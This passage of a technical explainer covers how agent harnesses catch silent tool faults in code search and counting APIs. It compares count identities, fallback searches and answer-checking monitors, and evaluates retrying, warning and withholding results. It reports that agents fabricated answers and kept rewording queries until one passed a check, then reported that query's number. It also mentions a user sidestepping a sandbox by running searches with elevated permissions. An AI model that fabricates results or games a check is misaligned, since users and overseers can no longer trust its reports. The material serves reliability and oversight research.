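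The parameter check can't catch a misspelled value, such as an invalid year, or examine a filter written inside a search string, such as `human[orgn]`. The count identity or the value-swap check caught the misspelled value in all 15 tests on the three APIs that ignored such values.

Any check that relies only on the service's own answers can miss errors that are consistent with each other. The researchers built a service that inflated its counts and adjusted the related answers to match, and the full identity check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts. Detecting such a fault requires an independent source.

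### The count identity in code search

The same idea applies to code search, although the SilentGuard experiments did not include it. Every file that a search covers either contains the pattern or doesn't, so the number of files with matches and the number without should add up to the total searched. Ripgrep can list the two groups with `--files-with-matches` and `--files-without-match`.

For example, a project might have 40 files, one of which defines `parse_config`. The harness gets the search tool's own file count by asking it to list every file it covers, and gets an independent count from `git ls-files`, which lists the files that git tracks.

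| Search tool | With pattern | Without pattern | Tool's own total | `git ls-files` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 1 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| Always returns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Searches only `src/cli` | 0 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| Skips `src/settings` | 0 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Reads every file but overlooks the match | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All of these tools pass when the number of files with matches plus the number without is compared with the tool's own total. A tool that always returns nothing passes because 0 + 0 = 0. An independent total exposes the three tools that don't cover the whole project. It can't expose the last one, because a file with an overlooked match is counted as a file without matches, which leaves the sum unchanged. A known-answer query can catch that fault if the tool also overlooks the known line.

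Comparing file lists is better than comparing totals because it shows which files are missing and prevents two errors from canceling out. The harness has to allow for intended differences, such as hidden files that git tracks and ripgrep skips, or new files that git doesn't track yet.

`git ls-files` doesn't list the files of a separate repository nested inside the one where it runs, so it would have missed the same files that Cursor's tools missed. For projects with nested repositories, the harness should get its file list by walking through the folders on disk.

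### Checks learned from normal results

Writing a rule for every tool takes work, so Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive rules automatically from results collected when the tools worked. Each rule must hold in every example and be supported by a minimum number of examples. For instance, a field counts as "always positive" if it has at least three recorded values, all of them positive. Other rules cover missing fields, data types, known categories, the order of dates, and values that should repeat part of the request. The method produced 15,041 rules from 400 tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

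| Test | Results flagged |
|---|---|
| Silent faults in ToolMaze | 79.6% |
| Normal results in ToolMaze | 1.39% |
| Faults modelled on real incidents | About 46% |
| Recorded responses from public tools, with no faults added | 0.80% |

The false-alarm rate applies to each result, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a long task. In a separate test without faults, 14 of 114 runs had at least one. The incident-based faults are a better guide to how the detector would handle new problems, because their author had not seen the rules. The detector caught 83% of those that changed a structured value, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. In each of the two test runs, it caught none of the eight results that had been cut short.

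Learned rules are poorly suited to detecting false empty results. If the examples include one genuine "no matches", the detector learns that an empty result is normal. If they include none, it may learn that the number of matches is always positive and flag every empty result, including correct ones. Learned rules had a similar problem in SilentGuard's tests on silently wrong counts, where they raised an alarm in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the normal ones.

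The detector may still be useful for finding unreliable tools in production logs. Its alarms on the recorded responses came from 54 of 427 tools, and some of the alarms flagged error messages inside responses marked as successful.

### Asking a second model

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM component called Silent Error Review. After a tool call, it gives a language model the user's question, the tool's response and, optionally, the tool's specification. The model judges whether the response accomplished the request fully, partially or not at all. The component is meant to catch failures such as a "No results found" message returned with a success status.

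ALTK's documentation page, *Silent Review*, reports that the component raised an agent's average success rate on a set of database questions from 6.8% to 12.7%. Neither source gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the component was right. The documentation recommends it for long or tabular responses, where a reader can find signs of an error, unlike in a bare "No matches found".

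A model reviewer does much better when it sees the results of extra queries. In the SilentGuard study, a model given the results of the count check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the normal ones. Without those results, blocking every answer the model judged untrustworthy reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 70.8%. A harness that already has the check's results can apply the identity itself, which is faster than asking a model and raises fewer false alarms.

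Diagnosing a fault after a run is also hard for models. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave models a condensed record of a faulty run, with each step shortened to one line, and asked which of ten fault types had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### A checking procedure for code search

The harness can combine the quicker checks and run the others only when a search returns no results. In this pseudocode, `expected_files` lists the files on disk without using the search tool, leaving out those excluded on purpose, and `covered_files` has the search tool list the files it reads.

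```
function checked_search(pattern, folder):
    if folder does not exist:
        return FAILED

    r = search(pattern, folder)

    if r.timed_out or r.exit_status is not 0 or 1:
        if r.matches or r.files_searched > 0:
            return INCOMPLETE
        return FAILED
    if r.matches:
        return INCOMPLETE if r.truncated else MATCHES
    if r.exit_status == 0 or r.files_searched == 0:
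        return FAILED        # lost matches, or nothing searched

    # The search reports no matches, so test the tool.
    file, line = read_known_line(expected_files(folder))
    if file not in search(line, folder).files:
        return FAILED
    if expected_files(folder) - covered_files(folder):
        return INCOMPLETE
    if second_tool(pattern, folder) finds a match in expected_files(folder):
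        return FAILED
    return NO_MATCHES
```

The harness needs to run extra checks only when a search returns nothing. Each empty result requires two more searches and two lists of files, and the harness can reuse the lists until the files change. If a quarter of all searches come back empty, these checks add about one search for every two that the agent makes.

The procedure still returns "no matches" if the agent misspells the function's name or if both tools read the same outdated copy of the project. The table compares the procedure with the other methods.

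| Method | Faults it catches | Faults it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection before release | Lost errors, and known problems with paths and platforms | Faults nobody thought to test | Developer time |
| Known-answer query | A broken tool, a missing index, a hidden folder that contains the known line | Gaps elsewhere in the project | One search |
| Exit status, errors and file count | Crashes, rejected patterns, lost matches | An index that wrongly reports success | Almost none |
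| Empty-result rates | Faults tied to a version or platform | Rare faults and those present from the start | Logging and analysis |
| Second search tool | Faults in parts the tools don't share | Shared faults, such as an outdated copy | One search per empty result |
| Independent list of files | Wrong folder, skipped files | Overlooked matches in files the tool reads | One or two file listings |
| Count identity | Ignored filters and capped totals | Errors that affect both halves consistently | Two queries per condition |
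| Value-swap check | Ignored filters | Filters that the service applies wrongly | One query per filter |
| Parameter check | Misnamed filters | Wrong values, filters inside a search string | None at run time |
| Learned rules | Missing fields and abnormal values | Plausible text, shortened results, most false empty results | Examples of normal results |
| Review by a model | Visible problems in long responses | Results that look normal | One or more model calls |

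## What should the harness do with a result it does not trust?

When a result fails a check, the harness can repeat the call, use another tool, warn the model, withhold the result or repair it. The best choice depends on how long the fault lasts, how reliable the check is and whether another tool can supply the answer.

| Action | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Short faults, such as a timeout or a locked database | Repeating a payment or message that already went through |
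| Use another tool | Lasting faults in one tool | The second tool may have the same fault |
| Warn the model | Uncertain checks, when another tool is available | The model uses the result anyway |
| Withhold the result | Results that a reliable check has shown to be wrong | The user gets no answer |
| Repair automatically | Known faults, when the harness can confirm the correction | A wrong repair looks trustworthy |

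### Sending the call again

Retrying is the only one of these actions that needs no check, because the harness can send every call twice and keep the second response. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested this "blind retry" on ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of simulated tools. The table shows the average share of tasks that seven open models completed when a tool silently returned wrong data.

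| Calls affected by the fault | No retry | Every call sent twice | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| The first two | 32.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| All | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

SilentGuard, the study's own harness, repeats a call only if the result fails a check. On ToolMaze, blind retry did better than SilentGuard on short faults, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Blind retry probably did better because the only checks possible for ToolMaze's tools are rules learned from normal results, which miss some faults.

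Blind retries hardly helped with persistent faults. When agents queried real research APIs that always ignore a misnamed filter, they gave wrong counts in 89.5% of runs with blind retries and 89.8% without them.

Blind retry also repeats actions. In ToolMaze, it caused an average of 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. These actions were simulated, but a real agent that retried blindly could charge a customer twice.

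Retrying can be unsafe even when the error is visible. A service may send a message and then time out before confirming it, so the agent sees an error and sends the message again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a harness that first checks whether the action took effect. It retries only if the action did not take effect, and it reuses the original request's idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

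One experiment tested Gemini Flash-Lite agents on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, agents that retried immediately duplicated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. Checking whether the action had already been completed before retrying reduced both figures to 20% and raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. Some duplicates remained, possibly because a service can take time to show a completed action, so the check may read outdated records.

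Each figure covers only 25 runs. The prompt also told the agents in the comparison group to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so the keys may explain part of the improvement. In a separate test on the customer task, checking without retrying succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying immediately.

A code search changes nothing in the project, so repeating it only takes time. One retry is reasonable after a timeout but pointless after ripgrep rejects a pattern. Retrying also didn't help with Cursor's worktree fault, which *Agent's Grep/Glob tools silently return zero results inside any Cursor-managed Worktree* describes as lasting more than 15 minutes.

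### Warning the model or withholding the result

The SilentGuard study compares these actions in the most detail, using a benchmark called AgentOrchBench. In each of its 36 tasks, the agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a count, so the agent can't inspect the records to see whether a filter worked.

The researchers tested six silent faults, each of which affected every call in a run. Depending on the fault, the catalogue ignored the last filter, ignored one field, treated "and" as "or", ignored "not", never reported more than 5 records, or added one to the count. Seven open models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one. To detect faults, the harness sent extra queries and checked whether the counts added up.

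| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Sent every request twice | 74.4% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 88.3% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and named other tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warned it and permitted abstention | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
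| Accepted only checked counts, but left the failed count visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| Withheld the failed count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
| Repaired the count | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

**A warning alone** barely helped. In an earlier version of this test, the models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on normal runs to 0.43 after a warning, but they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the warned runs.

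The warning was much more effective when the prompt also told the model that it could answer "the count cannot be determined". Wrong answers fell to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. With the same permission but no warning, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the models had no sign that a particular count was false.

**Withholding** the suspect count worked for every model, and none answered wrongly more than 3.7% of the time. When a count fails the check, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes it from the response and tells the agent to try a different query or say that it can't determine the count.

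SilentGuard also checks the final answer. It accepts a count only from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. This stops the agent from dropping a condition and reporting the count for a broader search. After rejecting two answers, the harness itself reports that the count can't be determined.

Removing the number from an untrusted result is important. When the harness left it visible, one model still gave wrong answers in 24.8% of runs. In about half of the wrong answers across all models, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed the check, then reported the number that query returned.

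Another test examined how the harness used evidence, separately from how good the evidence was. A second model judged each count after seeing the results of the extra queries. When the harness passed on this verdict as advice, 71.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 6.1% when it blocked the counts that the second model rejected.

The researchers also ran three GPT-5.6 models. The table shows wrong answers under the same six faults.

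| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol responded well to a warning, but the other two models did not. Warnings also made all three less accurate when the catalogue worked. Their average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 71.8% with warnings and to 78.7% with warnings and permission, while withholding raised it to 98.1%. The researchers could not release the logs of these runs, so it is unclear why the warnings had this effect.

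Telling the GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly. This suggests they mostly refused to give a count. It is therefore better for the harness to run the check.

### The price of withholding

Withholding suspect results prevented wrong answers mainly by stopping agents from answering at all. In runs with faults, agents with SilentGuard were correct only 2.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% for unguarded agents.

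Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that ignored "not", under which the check rejects counts that are right.

The six fault types that the researchers wrote later were harder to catch. In 216 cases run without a language model, withholding reduced the share of wrong counts from 61.1% without a guard to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from results that had passed the check. Withholding also reduced the share of correct counts, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

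These figures describe services that are always faulty, whereas most real services usually work. The researchers calculate that if a quarter of tasks met a fault, an agent would answer 67% of tasks with SilentGuard and 90% without it. With SilentGuard, 3.3% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 24.6% without.

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. On the original faults, withholding is then better than no guard if a wrong answer loses more than 0.2 points. On the new faults, the threshold is about 0.5. The penalty for a wrong count in a medical report would easily exceed both thresholds, while the penalty for a wrong rough estimate that someone will check anyway might not.

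The harness can lose fewer correct answers by explaining how to correct the request. In tests on nine real APIs whose documentation gave a wrong filter name, the value-swap check alone left about as few wrong answers as the parameter check, but far fewer correct ones.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld counts when the filter had no effect | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Rejected the filter and listed the accepted names | 21.0% | 70.8% |

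### Repairing the result automatically

The repair version of the harness recalculated a failed count through other queries and returned the new value if that value passed a separate check. On the original faults, it gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. Under the same scoring rule, withholding would score better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 43 times the credit for a correct one.

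The new faults reversed this. In the 216 cases without a language model, repair produced 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, while withholding produced 41 correct and 53 wrong. The harness had marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified, so a user could not have told them apart from correct ones.

All 49 came from two fault types. In the first, part of the database timed out. Without a guard, the service returned wrong counts in 20 of 36 cases, and repair raised that to 34. In the second, the service counted some records twice, and every attempted repair was wrong. Repair worked perfectly on a third fault, in which the service skipped records with equal sort values.

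The recalculated counts came from the same faulty service, so agreement between them was weak evidence. A harness should repair a result automatically only if it can confirm the correction independently.

The researchers also asked for the identifiers of all matching records. The harness could then inspect each record and remove those that did not meet the conditions, but it could not restore records that the service never returned. On new faults, repair left 16.9% of lists wrong and 37.5% correct, while withholding left 11.5% wrong and 7.1% correct. If a code search misses a file, the harness needs another way to read the project to recover it.

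### Naming another tool in the warning

A warning is more useful when the agent can act on it. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested warnings on ToolMaze, where many tasks have a second tool that can do the same job. When a result broke a learned rule, the harness left the result visible, described the problem and listed the available tools that could redo the step. Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

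According to a further experiment with two DeepSeek models, most of this gain came from the list of tools. The harness attached the same general warning to every tool result, with or without the list.

| Message added to each result | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| A general warning | 30 |
| The same warning and a list of tools | 43 |

The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 3 to 20 percentage points. A detailed description of the problem did no better than a general warning, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

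After a warning in the main test, the agent's next action was to call a listed alternative 49% of the time and to retry the same tool 14% of the time. Two of the models were also tested with more room to reason, and warnings still raised their task completion from 17% to 34%.

In AgentOrchBench's counting tasks, no alternative tool could supply the right answer. Adding tool names to the warning made agents more willing to give up the false count, which reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%.

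Warnings also help little when agents can finish despite the fault. In a simulated shop, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without warnings when a fault made the payment total inconsistent. When a fault corrupted an order's status, warnings raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks. On fault-free ToolMaze tasks, agents given false warnings succeeded on five tasks they had otherwise failed and failed five they had otherwise completed, so the total stayed at 74 of 114.

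Leaving the result visible is sensible when the check may be wrong. SilentGuard follows this rule too. It withholds results that fail an exact check and adds a warning to those that fail a learned check. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, withholding results that failed a learned check gave a slightly lower success rate than adding a warning (32.1% versus 33.5%).

### Checking the final answer

A harness can also wait until the agent is ready to answer, then compare the answer with the evidence. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a monitor that does this in RetryRealistic, its environment of files, databases and web requests. The monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised.

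After the first visible error, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent up to five times. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies up to four tests:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none appears, the monitor rejects the answer.
2. **Restating.** If the answer has no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result more clearly.
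3. **Recalculating.** For a sum, average or count, code calculates the value again from the rows the agent retrieved. This test runs before the monitor rejects an answer as ungrounded, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. **Relevance.** A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

When the harness rejects an answer, it tells the agent to revise it. The agent can try once more, so a false alarm does less harm.

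| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Monitor without the relevance test | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents. Correct answers rose for three, with the largest gains for the two Llama models, but fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment did not test the final checks alone, so the stronger model's advice during the run may explain part of the improvement. This supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

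An earlier version asked the language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Testing values with code was more reliable because the model did not have to guess whether an answer was true.

The monitor had little effect when data was truncated. In 224 of 324 such runs, it never acted because no visible error had activated it. Recalculation didn't help either, because a correct sum of half the rows is consistent with the available data.

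A false empty search would go undetected in the same way, because "No matches found" is not a visible error and the conclusion that `parse_config` doesn't exist contains no number to check against the tool results.

### Recovering a code search with a second tool

The counting experiments did not test code search. In code search, a second tool can often read the same files, so the harness may be able to recover the answer instead of withholding it. A match also includes a path and line number, which the harness can confirm by opening the file. Automatic repair is therefore much safer for a missing match than for a count from a remote service.

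Suppose the index returns nothing for `parse_config`, but a direct search finds it in `src/settings/loader.py`. The harness can read that line, confirm the match and return this:

```
status: incomplete
src/settings/loader.py:14: def parse_config(path):
source: direct search of /work/app/src
The search index missed this match, so later searches will not use it.
```

The status is "incomplete" because finding one missing match doesn't show that the second tool found them all. If the second tool also passes the coverage checks, the harness can change the status to "matches".

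The harness should then repeat earlier searches of the same index that returned nothing. Those results are still in the model's context, and the agent may already have based a plan on them. If a repeated search finds something, the harness should tell the agent which earlier result was false.

Cursor leaves much of this recovery to the user and the model. In *Agent Grep/Glob tools return zero results for nested Git repository directories*, staff recommend a rule instructing the agent to search with `find`, `grep` and `rg` in the shell. This is good short-term advice for the index faults, because these commands read the files directly.

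As a permanent solution, the advice has several weaknesses:

- **The user has to discover the fault first.** The agent can't follow a rule that nobody has written, and a false empty result gives the user little reason to write one.
- **The shell can fail in other ways.** *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path* describes a ripgrep process that had waited 19 minutes for input. In *Rg/grep issue in sandbox*, a user reports that the sandbox often stopped search commands after 100 to 200 milliseconds, before they produced useful output. The user's workaround was to run them with elevated permissions, which weakens the protection the sandbox provides.
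- **The shell tool may share the fault.** In *Agent grep / glob returning zero results*, Cursor's staff suspected that ripgrep was treating the contents of git submodules as ignored files. Running `rg` in the shell could then miss them as well. The rule they suggested for this case names `ls`, `find` and `grep`, which don't apply git's ignore rules.
- **The rule can outlast the fault.** Nested repositories worked in a later version of Cursor, but an old rule would still send the agent to the shell.

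An automatic fallback avoids the first problem and can control the others. The harness can supply an explicit path, close the input stream, choose a program with different filters, and test the built-in tool again after an update. It can also run the second search without asking the user to approve a shell command, as long as the search stays within the folders the agent may already read.

The fallback must run after suspicious empty results as well as after errors. In *Agent Grep & Glob tools return empty for every query*, Cursor's fallback ran only after errors. The planned "not ready" signal would help when the index is unfinished, but not when it is wrongly marked complete. Running a direct search after every empty index result would cover both cases.

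The harness also needs a better fallback for some visible errors. In *Internal Grep Tool Fails*, ripgrep was missing, but GNU grep was available on the same computer. The harness could have used GNU grep, after translating the pattern if necessary.

A model can use many tokens if the harness leaves recovery to it. The user whose Cursor searches all came back empty reported that every model used 100,000 tokens on the problem at the start of each conversation. An extra search by the harness would use no tokens until it returned a result.

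### When every search fails

If both search programs fail but the harness can still read the files, it can search them itself by listing the folder, reading each text file and looking for the exact string. This is slower than ripgrep and doesn't support every pattern, but it is enough for simple checks, such as whether `parse_config` appears in `src`. The harness needs a time limit and must report any files it did not read.

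Sometimes this fails too, for instance because the sandbox denies access to the folder or the code is on a remote service that is down. The harness should then return a failure instead of the original "No matches found":

```
status: failed
No search tool could read /work/app/src/settings.
This result does not show whether parse_config exists.
You may answer that this could not be determined.
Do not add a replacement or delete code on the assumption that it is absent.
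```

The fourth line gives the agent permission to abstain, which made warnings far more effective in the counting tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* applies the same principle in its monitor's instructions, which define an honest report as the correct outcome when no alternative remains.

Enforcing this is harder in code search than in counting. SilentGuard can reject a final answer that contains an unchecked number, but a coding agent can act on a false empty result without mentioning it, by writing a second `parse_config` or deleting a function that appears to have no callers. The harness can require the user's approval for deletions that depend on a failed search. New code is harder to control, because blocking every new function would stop most useful work.

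For lower-risk changes, the agent can continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the missing result. Its final message should name the folder it could not search and any decision it postponed. In the `parse_config` example, the agent could tell the user that it added the command-line option but did not connect it to a settings loader, because it could not search `src/settings` for an existing one.
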